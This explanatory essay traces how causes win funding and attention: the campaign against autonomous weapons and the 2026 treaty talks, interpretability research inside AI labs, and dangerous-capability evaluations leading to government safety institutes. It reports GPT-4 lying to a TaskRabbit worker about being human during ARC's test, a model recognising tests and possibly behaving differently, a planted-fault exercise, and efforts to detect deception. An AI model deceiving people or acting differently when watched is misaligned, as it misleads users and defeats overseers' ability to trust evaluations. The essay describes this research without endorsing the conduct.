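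*Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues, 2014) reports on further focus groups with people who work on human security, which covers threats to civilians rather than to states. The participants mentioned five kinds of influence: the qualities of the people proposing an issue, those of the organisation considering it, the political context, the features of the issue, and relations within the network. When they judged specific candidate issues, they cited the last two far more consistently than the others. Focus groups show how practitioners explain their choices, which may differ from how they make them.

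The other evidence depends less on what people say about themselves. Carpenter measured how prominent each weapon was among disarmament groups and found that autonomous weapons, blinding lasers and depleted uranium all scored zero in 2009. She also used the links between organisations' websites to work out which organisations were central, but this method is crude. When Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen applied it to the killer-robots campaign, the highest-scoring member was the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which put much more of its effort into nuclear weapons.

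Her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014) compares three attempts to get an issue adopted. One sought help for civilians harmed by armies in war, another concerned autonomous weapons, and the third opposed the circumcision of infant boys. The third failed to win over the human rights movement, even though nearly three million boys are circumcised each year, according to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations.

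Smyhora's (2015) review of the book gives several reasons for the refusals in that third case. Amnesty International found it hard to act without medical proof of harm. The perpetrators would have been parents, who are hard to portray as villains. The World Health Organization and the UN's AIDS programme were promoting circumcision to reduce the spread of HIV. The campaign also had to compete with the one against female genital mutilation, which most people considered much more serious. Several of these objections concern the trouble that adoption would have caused with allies, as the theory predicts, and none shows that the practice is harmless.

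Carpenter lists several features that help an issue, including an obviously vulnerable victim, an obviously guilty perpetrator, emotional appeal and a credible solution. It also helps if the issue resembles the gatekeeper's existing work without duplicating it. In 2007 autonomous weapons had no victims or perpetrators, and Sharkey's code of conduct was a technical remedy. A ban at least gave the issue a solution that Human Rights Watch knew how to campaign for.

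### Victims, timing and the quality of the argument

According to many theories of advocacy, campaigns follow visible suffering or a disaster that forces people to notice it. The campaign against autonomous weapons is hard to explain either way, because in 2012 there was no known case of such a weapon killing anyone. Laura Boillot, a campaigner at Article 36, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that earlier campaigns had relied on victims' perspectives, which was impossible for this one. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen write that the earlier campaigns also fit these theories poorly.

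| Weapon | Campaign began | Victims by then | What had just happened among campaigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | 1992 | Very many, including in Afghanistan and Cambodia | Specialist groups had started work on mines in 1989 |
| Small arms | 1998 | Very many, including in the Rwandan genocide of 1994 | They had won the landmine treaty |
| Cluster munitions | 2003 | Many, including in Kosovo | The landmine treaty had been in force for four years |
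| Explosive weapons in towns | 2011 | Very many, including in Iraq from 2003 | The cluster munitions treaty had come into force in 2010 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2013 | None known | The same, and Article 36 had called for a ban |

Victims were evidently not enough to start a campaign. Civilian deaths from explosives in Iraq did not lead to one for eight years, and Amnesty and Human Rights Watch could raise little interest in small arms after Rwanda while attention was on landmines. The case of autonomous weapons shows that a cause could at least be adopted without victims.

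Political timing, in the sense of an outside event, is no better an explanation. No new weapon or scandal explains why 2012 was different from 2009, and two other campaigns against weapons were already competing for money and attention. A slower change is harder to rule out. Drone strikes were a familiar subject by 2012, and they may have made killer robots sound less like science fiction to people who would have laughed in 2007. A gradual shift like that has no date to compare with the organisations' decisions.

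The quality of the argument had hardly changed. Sharkey was already warning against the weapons in 2007, and Human Rights Watch interviewed him for its report. The organisations had not settled the main objection, held by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and others, that machines might reduce civilian deaths by making fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The report did add a fuller legal case, and Human Rights Watch (2020) later stressed the problem of accountability, because programmers, manufacturers and officers could all escape liability for an unlawful killing. Better arguments may well have helped to keep members, but they don't explain why groups that had ignored the issue for five years joined within weeks.

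### Did Human Rights Watch lead or follow?

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen accept that some organisations matter more than others, but dispute Carpenter's picture of gatekeepers who set the agenda. In their view, a small group of professionals, who move between organisations and know each other from earlier campaigns, look for new problems that suit their skills once an old campaign winds down. Organisations also compete to be early, because whoever founds a coalition decides what it will demand. Large ones often wait until an issue has gained support, then join to avoid losing control of it.

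Seven of the eight groups on the steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013 had been closely involved in the landmine campaign, or had leaders who were. Wareham had worked on landmines under Jody Williams, who led that campaign. Williams commented extensively on *Losing Humanity*, which her husband, Steven Goose of Human Rights Watch, edited. Wareham recalled that the groups at the founding meeting first agreed on the goal and then invited others to endorse it. They chose a complete ban, the demand they knew from landmines, although Sharkey's committee and, less directly, the ICRC favoured regulation. That choice also let the campaigners avoid a technical debate about degrees of autonomy, in which the roboticists would have been the experts.

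They are also right about a speech that Carpenter treats as a turning point. In September 2011 the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, discussed autonomous systems at a meeting in San Remo, and she argues that this made the issue respectable. But he said that nobody had yet turned the technology into a weapon, and asked his audience to consider that it might spare civilians. That hardly sounds like a call for a campaign, though a mention by the ICRC's president may still have made the subject easier to raise.

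Their account of timing is less convincing. They say that campaigns begin when the end of an earlier one frees people and money, but by their own evidence campaigners were short of both in 2012. The campaign against nuclear weapons doesn't fit either. Doctors launched it in 2007, three years before the cluster munitions treaty came into force, and only its later humanitarian version fits their account.

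The order of events in 2012 partly supports each side. Article 36 made its call first, which contradicts the idea that everyone waits for the largest organisations. But Human Rights Watch had put the issue in a planning memo five months earlier, and dozens of groups joined only after it committed itself. Carpenter's theory explains the long silence and the sudden rush better than it explains why the gatekeeper finally agreed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen explain that decision better because they look at the people inside the organisation and what they stood to gain. Smyhora had criticised Carpenter's book for leaving out those personal interests. In that respect Goose and Wareham resemble a champion at a philanthropic funder, although they could commit staff time and contacts rather than grants.

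### Who paid

The campaign's money is much harder to trace than its members. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, who interviewed its organisers, give neither a budget nor a list of donors. Human Rights Watch must have paid some of the cost, because it employed the coordinator and ran the coalition. Wareham told the researchers in 2017 that funding "has just been dropping off" and that member groups were struggling to keep the necessary staff. Boillot blamed the shortage on the three parallel weapons campaigns, which drew on the same limited funds.

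This evidence is not enough to date when funding for the autonomous weapons cause passed $10 million, or even to firmly call it a funded cause. It does qualify as a field, because several independent organisations paid people to work on it and met regularly at the same talks. It is less certain how much work those people did. In June 2017 the website of the Women's International League's disarmament section had 28 mentions of "killer robots", against 228 of "nuclear ban negotiations". That count exaggerates the gap, because states were then weeks away from adopting a treaty against nuclear weapons. But Boillot also named explosive weapons and the nuclear ban as Article 36's top priorities that year, so few people may have worked on autonomous weapons full time despite the long list of members.

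Some AI safety money has probably gone to work on autonomous weapons as well. The Future of Life Institute, which distributed Musk's gift, now campaigns for a treaty under the name "slaughterbots". Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen mention no frontier lab or large philanthropist in their history of the campaign's origins.

### Thirteen years of talks

Adoption of the cause took only months once Human Rights Watch had decided, but policy has been far slower. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each had a treaty in force seven years after they began. Thirteen years after the campaign against autonomous weapons launched in London, no treaty deals specifically with these weapons.

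Much of the delay comes from the treaty's requirement that members decide by consensus, which lets a single government block the rest. The campaign also started without a sponsor like Canada, which had championed the landmine ban. Britain said in 2015 that existing law was sufficient, and France, Israel, Russia and the United States ruled out negotiating new law. By November 2018, 28 countries had called for a ban, 26 of them associated with the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries. Many of these worried mainly that rich countries would pull further ahead militarily, while the campaigners' case was humanitarian. In 2022 Human Rights Watch complained of nearly a decade of talks "with no tangible results" (Common Dreams, 2022).

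On 4 September 2026 the treaty's group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The experts listed elements for a future instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The next step was up to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty and the campaign, asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The campaigners had originally wanted a ban, so this moved them partway towards the regulation that Sharkey's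 committee had wanted.

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed opening such negotiations (NetNewsLedger, *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules*, 2026). Halfway through the week, 98 of the treaty's 128 members supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but that majority was not enough. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), though advocates also blamed the United States.

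The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will spend two years drafting an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*, the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the result could be binding, non-binding or a mixture. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the mandate a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC, which had once declined to take up the issue, regretted a missed opportunity.

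The mandate is an advance on a decade of discussion, since governments have now agreed to draft a text. But the countries that objected in November will still have a veto in 2028. The alternative is to negotiate elsewhere without them, as campaigners did for landmines. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, written after the previous review conference, argues for this because such treaties have changed the behaviour even of states that never signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), published on the day the conference closed, also calls for taking the issue to another forum.

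Delay is more serious now than it was in 2013. Amnesty's Carolyn Horn said before the conference that reports of armies testing and deploying autonomous weapons were growing, much sooner than the 20 to 30 years that experts had predicted to Human Rights Watch. But public information often doesn't show how much a person was involved in a particular attack. Journalists have described Israeli systems called Lavender and The Gospel, which helped the army identify suspected targets in Gaza. Prompt Media warns against confusing such tools with weapons that decide and strike on their own. The humanitarian campaigners may therefore soon be able to point to victims, which they couldn't do at the start, but be unable to prove that a machine chose them.

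## Interpretability research grows inside AI companies

Interpretability research grew mostly inside AI companies, which makes it the best case for judging how a lab's hiring affects a cause. By contrast, no frontier lab appears in the early history of the campaign against autonomous weapons.

A neural network learns its rules through training, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. People can inspect the weights but can't tell just by looking at them how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the network's internal parts compute. In networks that recognise images, researchers found artificial neurons (small units that each pass on a signal) that responded to wheels. They also found one that responded to cars, partly based on whether the wheel neurons were active lower down in the picture. Researchers call connected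 parts that do a job like this a circuit. Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives an example from a language model. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates an internal representation of Texas, which combines with the idea of a capital to activate Austin.

Interpretability matters for safety because a misaligned system might behave well whenever people test it. Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, compares relying on a model's outward behaviour to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but it isn't reliable.

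### From one researcher to several labs

Chris Olah was one of the junior researchers whose guesses about transformative AI helped change Karnofsky's priorities. According to Amodei, Olah was among the first to try to study the inner workings of neural networks systematically, initially at Google and then at OpenAI, though Amodei admits his account reflects what he happened to see. *Circuits*, a series of articles that Olah and his colleagues began publishing in the online journal *Distill* in March 2020, is the closest thing this case has to a landmark text. A company was already paying for the work before the series appeared.

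In 2021 Amodei, Olah and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic. They made interpretability central to the company and turned from images to language. They soon found mechanisms that copied text and continued patterns, but most neurons responded to several unrelated concepts. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each one over many neurons, which researchers call superposition. Superposition slowed progress until Anthropic and others found a way to separate some of the concepts. The company has since identified more than 30 million concepts in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

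Other companies and universities followed. Tom McGrath founded a mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind, and OpenAI continued some work. David Bau at Northeastern University and Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard led academic groups. Most specialist organisations came later. The LessWrong dataset lists a wave of them in 2024, including Goodfire, Transluce, Guide Labs, Tilde and Simplex.

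AI safety as a whole had a dedicated organisation for fifteen years before a large funder arrived. Interpretability had company teams before it had many organisations of its own, and the earliest philanthropic grants with known dates are from 2022. It's hard to identify an event that triggered the field's growth. The number of papers barely rose in 2022 and doubled only in 2024, well over a year after the launch of ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have mattered more to governments. When the US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant for interpretability research, its director justified it by saying that chatbots had changed society's relationship with AI.

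### What a lab gives and what it takes away

A company and a philanthropist can pay the same person to study the same question, but the company supplies more than money. For one thing, its employees don't need to find new funding every two years. Bau's group, by contrast, received four Open Philanthropy awards in under three years. The first came in April 2022, and the second, that November, was for $562,128 over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) records a further $116,072, and its *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research* (2024) records another $1,095,017 over two years.

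Access to models probably matters more. To see how a model works, a researcher needs its weights and its internal activity as it runs, and the companies with the most capable models keep both private. Large models often have more than 100 billion weights, so few universities own the equipment to run one. According to NSF, academics had no way to look inside the leading models, and it gave Northeastern the $9 million to build a shared platform for that purpose. But the platform covers only open models, whose makers publish the weights, so a professor using it still can't look inside Claude or GPT. Amodei thinks many parts of the subject don't need huge computing power, so an academic with a small model can contribute. But someone who wants to know whether the most capable systems are deceiving people has to work at the company that built them or get its permission.

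The prestige of a lab job is harder to measure. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), safety researchers named mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations (tests of a model's behaviour alone) and governance research as the directions that excited them most. The backing of famous companies probably helped interpretability make that list, but prestige can't be the whole explanation, because governance research made it too and most of that work happens outside the companies.

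The field gives up some independence when its research moves inside AI companies. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that studies and builds open models, argues that decisions about AI shouldn't rest with the employees of a few companies that develop it for profit. A company can choose which findings to publish, and it can drop the work altogether. OpenAI dissolved its team on controlling superhuman AI in May 2024, ten months after promising it a fifth of the company's computing power.

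The people who judge the field's progress also tend to know one another. McGrath left DeepMind and became chief scientist of Goodfire. In an essay urging everyone to put more resources into interpretability, Amodei thanks McGrath for comments on a draft. In the same month, Anthropic bought shares in Goodfire. Wattenberg, whose Harvard group has Open Philanthropy funding, also commented on the draft. None of this is improper, and Amodei says openly that his company invests in such start-ups. But outsiders can consult few experts who have no stake in the result.

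Outsiders also lose track of the spending. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic, including interpretability under Olah, but gives a question mark instead of a leader's name for two of them. If a careful reviewer can't find out who runs a team, outsiders are unlikely to find out its budget.

### The missing money

The LessWrong dataset counts about 34 interpretability papers in 2020, 69 in 2021, 81 in 2022, 125 in 2023, 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025. It also lists $1.04 million in itemized grants for interpretability, and puts the number of papers at about 37 times what those grants would have produced at the average research direction's rate of papers per grant dollar.

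Taken literally, the figures imply that 1,223 papers cost about $850 each, which would hardly pay a researcher for a week.

Some of the missing money came from grants that the dataset left out. The largest that is easy to find is Open Philanthropy's grant of $2,642,273 over four years to EleutherAI, for research by Nora Belrose and the people she hired. Open Philanthropy also gave the Harvard group $1 million, in January 2024 according to *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*, a copy of the grant record on the aggregator Longterm Wiki. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* (2024) records $737,000 for research, course materials and mentoring led by Atticus Geiger. Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research* lists $230,000 for a start-up. Open Philanthropy also gave $70,000 to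 Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, who was working at Google DeepMind by 2025. Together with the Northeastern awards, these eight grants come to about $6.5 million.

| Kind of money | Main recipients | Published total |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grants | Universities, EleutherAI, small groups and individuals | About $6.5 million, against $1 million in the dataset |
| Government grant | Northeastern University's shared platform | $9 million |
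| Company payrolls and computing | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | None |
| Venture capital | Goodfire | $207 million, of which the dataset lists $50 million separately |

Replacing the dataset's figure with the $6.5 million cuts the ratio from 37 to about 6, and adding the NSF grant cuts it to about 2.5. So most of the gap comes from how the dataset counts funding. These corrected ratios are probably too low, because the dataset must also have missed grants in other research directions, and including those would lower the average that interpretability is compared with.

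The award announced in Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2 May 2024) brought the total for grants with known dates on the corrected list above $10 million. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had probably spent more than that well before then.

Interpretability seems to have grown along with AI safety research in general. Its paper count rose 9.5-fold between 2021 and 2025, while the dataset's count of all safety papers rose 10.9-fold. The comparison is rough because the two counts use different search phrases. Interpretability also seems to be the largest area of safety research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a separate count of papers at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, puts it ahead of every other kind.

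Goodfire has raised more than thirteen times as much venture capital, over three rounds, as all the published grants combined. 01net's *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box of Generative AI* reports the first round in 2024, for tools that let developers inspect and edit a model's behaviour. Menlo Ventures led the $50 million round that followed in April 2025, and SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) lists Anthropic among the investors. In February 2026 Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Some of this money pays for a commercial product and the people who sell it, so not all of it is research funding.

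### Did the methods work?

Discouraging results in 2025 did not slow funding for interpretability research. They concerned sparse autoencoders, the tool that Anthropic and others had used to untangle superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal activity from a very long list of features, using only a few at a time. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to stand for something a person can name. One feature Anthropic found stood for music that expresses discontent.

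Features that people can read are not always useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team once made scaling up sparse autoencoders one of its two main goals. In 2025, team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that learns directly from the network's internal activity. The probe did better and took little compute. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders.

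Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion across many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Sparse autoencoders looked promising for some other jobs, such as spotting mislabelled or poor-quality data, but simple methods could match them there too. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers describe how good results repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong competing method. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to perform better, which makes the finding more credible. However, it is not fully independent of DeepMind's finding, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

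Both tests favoured the probe in one respect, because they looked for concepts chosen in advance. A probe needs labelled examples of whatever it should detect, so it can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder might, which is what a safety researcher worried about unknown dangers would most want. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders could still be useful for tasks they didn't study.

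In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, one group deliberately trained a fault into a model and other groups tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. Amodei doesn't claim that they would have failed without the tools.

In May 2026 Anthropic published natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into ordinary text. According to the LessWrong dataset, the company used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Anthropic found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 16 to 26% of benchmark transcripts, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Interpretability research is meant to detect this, because a model that notices a test may behave differently with real users. But the method's descriptions could be fluent and still wrong, and researchers without access to Claude's weights can't repeat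 the audit to check them.

In its 2026 call for interpretability proposals, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, described probes that learn from labelled examples as the best current way to detect deceptive behaviour in language models. But it added that no detector works for every kind of deception, and that nobody can reliably make a model completely truthful. The programme offers $300,000 to $1 million per project, and may lead to much larger sums if it produces real progress. Schmidt Sciences wants tools that beat methods with no access to a model's weights, and it won't fund work on sparse autoencoders that doesn't test whether they help to monitor or steer a model. These conditions seem to be a response to the field's disappointments in 2025.

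Investors reacted differently to the two disappointing studies. Goodfire had advertised its researchers as pioneers of sparse autoencoders. Ten months after its $50 million round, with both studies already public, it raised $150 million from investors including Eric Schmidt. They may have been backing the team or betting on newer methods. Anthropic had likewise committed to interpretability in 2021, when the main successes were in networks that recognise images. Most of the money therefore came because people expected the methods to work, and the evidence that they do is still mixed. Amodei's target is for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

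### A topic with customers

Interpretability has paying customers, so someone could fairly object that it's useless as a guide to how moral or political concerns get funded. The law may require mortgage lenders to explain their decisions, which keeps them from using a system that nobody understands, and VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* mentions medical diagnosis as another such case. A company can also use interpretability to find out why its product fails. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from the research, and told competitors who disliked the idea to invest in it themselves. It's hard to imagine a similar sales pitch for preventing AI from suffering, or for stopping a few people from using AI to seize power, which might require a company to restrict itself first.

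The objection is right about the recent money. The $207 million came from investors who want a return, and moral argument would not have raised it. The objection is weaker about the beginning. When Anthropic put interpretability at the centre of its plans in 2021, it had nothing to sell, and its founders were worried about systems they couldn't control. They could hire people to work on a concern they already held, just as Karnofsky could make grants. But even here a purely moral motive is hard to establish, because understanding models better could also help a company build more capable ones.

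Labs do sometimes hire for concerns that have no customers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a team at Anthropic that works on the welfare of the models themselves. But interpretability researchers could leave a lab and find willing investors, and the companies they founded then became further employers in the field. Someone who leaves a lab to work on a concern without customers has to find a philanthropist or a government to fund it, and that funder may never have received an application on the subject before.

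## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the arrival of government money

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Testers give the model questions or realistic tasks and analyse what it does. If it proves good at hacking, its developer can train it to refuse hacking requests from the general public or delay its release. In 2022 hardly anyone outside the AI companies did this work. By the end of 2023 the British and American governments had each announced an institute for it.

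The people who shaped the government response had started work before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, although evaluations, unlike interpretability research, seem to have a clear triggering event in that launch.

### ARC Evals and the TaskRabbit test

Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy while he worked at OpenAI, later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that did theoretical research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2022 ARC hired Beth Barnes to explore whether outsiders could independently test the most advanced models. Barnes had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Christiano stayed with the theoretical work, according to PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. Open Philanthropy appears to have recommended about $1.5 million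 for ARC as a whole that year.

Barnes's team, ARC Evals, looked mainly for one danger, which Barnes describes in *ARC Evals new report* as a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to unfamiliar challenges. A model that could do all this might be very hard to switch off.

A language model only produces text, so the testers connected it to a program that could act. The program gave the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of permitted actions. The model chose an action, the program carried it out and reported the result, and the model chose again. A person watched and could step in.

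OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a safety document that described ARC's tests. ARC had found the model ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources. ARC published its own note on GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude on 17 March, according to METR's *Research*. By then the press had already reported one episode from the tests, under headlines such as Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023). A captcha is a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and the subcontractor was a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs.

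The full record, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, is less dramatic. The researchers had told the model that it couldn't solve captchas and should hire someone to open an account with a captcha-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no web browser, so a researcher carried out its clicks and typed back what the screen showed. When the model later generated a plan to pass a captcha to another copy of itself, the researcher deleted the plan and wrote in a hint to ask the worker.

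Then the worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model reasoned that it shouldn't reveal that it was, and replied that it had a vision impairment. It submitted the worker's answer, but the captcha had expired, and the researcher ended the test.

ARC suggested hiring a person, but the model came up with the lie. ARC Evals said the excerpt drew "more attention than we anticipated". That attention probably helped the cause, since a machine lying to a stranger is much easier to understand than a table of test scores.

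### From one taskforce to seven institutes

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and later turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which it announced in November around an international summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced an institute the same month, and Japan established one in February 2024. This chronology comes from *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* by Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024). They count seven jurisdictions with such a body by October 2024, including the European Union, Singapore, Canada and France, and say that the British process heavily influenced the American and Japanese ones.

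The British, American and Japanese institutes were technical bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory power. They mainly evaluated AI systems for risks such as cyberattacks and the misuse of chemistry and biology. The British institute had dozens of researchers, while the American one had about a dozen staff and $10 million.

In late October 2023, OpenAI announced Preparedness, a team to test its own models for catastrophic risks. Unlike in interpretability, the best-known company team appeared after a nonprofit had tested a frontier model and a government had committed £100 million. The companies had people probing their models for flaws before the announcement, however.

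### Kingdon's policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea of a policy window in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He argued that governments act when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment coincide. The three develop largely independently, and the window soon closes, so people who have promoted a proposal for years have to attach it quickly to whatever problem officials have just noticed.

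ChatGPT made AI a recognised problem, but a vague one. People worried about cheating in schools, lost jobs, false news and which countries would own the technology. The tests of GPT-4 suggested a more specific worry, that a model itself might be dangerous. They also suggested a response that officials could copy, which was to hire people to test models.

Dangerous-capability evaluations were a ready proposal, and ARC Evals had already tried them on two companies' models. According to METR's *Updates*, its staff also made a submission in June 2023 to a US government consultation on making AI companies accountable. On 26 September, five weeks before the Bletchley summit, ARC Evals published the outline of a "responsible scaling policy", in which a company promises stronger safeguards as tests show that its models are becoming more dangerous. By February 2025 eight companies, including OpenAI,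 Google DeepMind and Meta, had published similar policies.

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted the country to lead on a new technology, and an institute that could only test and advise let him pursue this without passing a law or fighting the companies. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had published a widely read essay that April about the race to build extremely powerful AI, became the taskforce's chair in June. Christiano joined the American institute in 2024 as its head of AI safety. According to an automated fact-check in Longterm Wiki's *Personnel*, he turned down a role on ARC Evals' board because of the government job. In both countries, someone who already held the concern got a position backed by public money, much as Karnofsky had with private money at Open Philanthropy.

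The order of events doesn't fit the theory perfectly. The title of the British announcement in April described a taskforce to help the country "build and adopt next generation of safe AI", which sounds at least as much like industrial policy as a search for dangerous capabilities. The budget came first, and the focus on testing frontier models became clear only over the following months. Kingdon's account allows for this, because he expected determined people to redirect opportunities that others had created. But then ChatGPT and the political moment may explain why there was £100 million to spend, while Hogarth and the evaluators explain how it was spent.

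An event that draws attention to a problem helps some proposals more than others. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The call had the same event behind it as the evaluators' proposals, came in the same months, and got more publicity, but no government adopted it. A pause would have required governments to stop rich companies from doing something legal, and nobody had shown how to enforce it. Testing needed only a modest budget and some cooperation from the companies.

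Policy windows, like triggering events, are easy to find in hindsight. If Britain had done nothing in 2023, an analyst could have said that the political moment was wrong. The theory is more useful where it identifies conditions that an observer could have checked in 2022, such as whether anyone had a proposal that had worked once and staff who could run it on a larger scale. Evaluations met both conditions, but only just. Even without ARC, governments would probably have tested AI models for hacking ability, since their security agencies already test software for weaknesses, but they might have taken much longer to test whether a model could copy itself.

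### How much of the money was for evaluations?

The LessWrong dataset records no itemized money for evaluations before 2024 and about $96.7 million from 2024 on, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. The entries behind that total look quite different from the sudden rise in funding it suggests.

| Funder or body | Sum counted as evaluation money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's institute | $36.5 million | Its budget for five years |
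| Australia's institute | $19.7 million | Its budget for four years |
| American institute | $10 million | Its budget for 2024–25 |
| EU AI Office | $9.8 million | An office that also regulates AI across the EU |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | Research on the science of evaluations |
| AI Safety Fund | $9.2 million | Biological, cyber and agent evaluations |
| Open Philanthropy | $1.5 million | One grant |

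The four government bodies account for $76 million, or 79% of the total, but they also write standards, do research and negotiate with other governments. Only the remaining $20.7 million was specifically for evaluations. The EU figure is also uncertain, because the dataset uses €9.08 million while Araujo and colleagues give €46.5 million in setup funding.

The table leaves out the largest sum, $159 million for Britain's taskforce and institute, because the dataset files it under field-building. At the dataset's exchange rate, $125 million of this is the original £100 million, and the rest matches the £27 million Alignment Project, the institute's fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Not all of that is public money. The project includes £5.6 million from OpenAI and support from Microsoft, Anthropic and others, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's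 *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The dataset omits an October 2024 grant to Barnes's group from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative run from TED.

So much is misfiled that the sudden jump in 2024 mostly reflects how the dataset sorts its entries. The most sensible date for evaluation funding passing $10 million is November 2023, when Britain gave the successor to its taskforce a mandate centred on testing. Counting only money specifically for evaluations moves the date to 2025, or to October 2024 if the Audacious grant was large enough. Even the earliest of these dates is a year after ChatGPT's release. Evaluations were still a fringe concern before then, and the only sum on record is ARC's $1.5 million, part of which paid for theory.

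### The institutes lose the word "safety"

In January 2025 President Trump repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had asked developers to share safety test results, and replaced it with one about American leadership. In February France hosted the next summit in the Bletchley series, the AI Action Summit. Araujo and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that France might start a second wave of institutes more focused on innovation. Also in February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year.

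The British change was smaller than it looked. Critics had accused the institute of neglecting fairness and bias well before the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and the institute had studied cyberattacks from the start. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step network attack.

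The institute also remained concerned that AI systems might pursue goals of their own. In February 2026 the Alignment Project awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, and ministers presented them as a way to build public trust in AI and so spread its economic benefits. The research itself had changed less than the reasons given for funding it. That case for the funding is harder to make if AI companies become impatient with the institute, but several of them were paying into the fund.

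The American institute moved further from its original role. It still tests models for cyber and biological risks, but it was also told to protect American companies from foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome. Representing the industry abroad will make it awkward for the institute to publish bad news about the industry's products.

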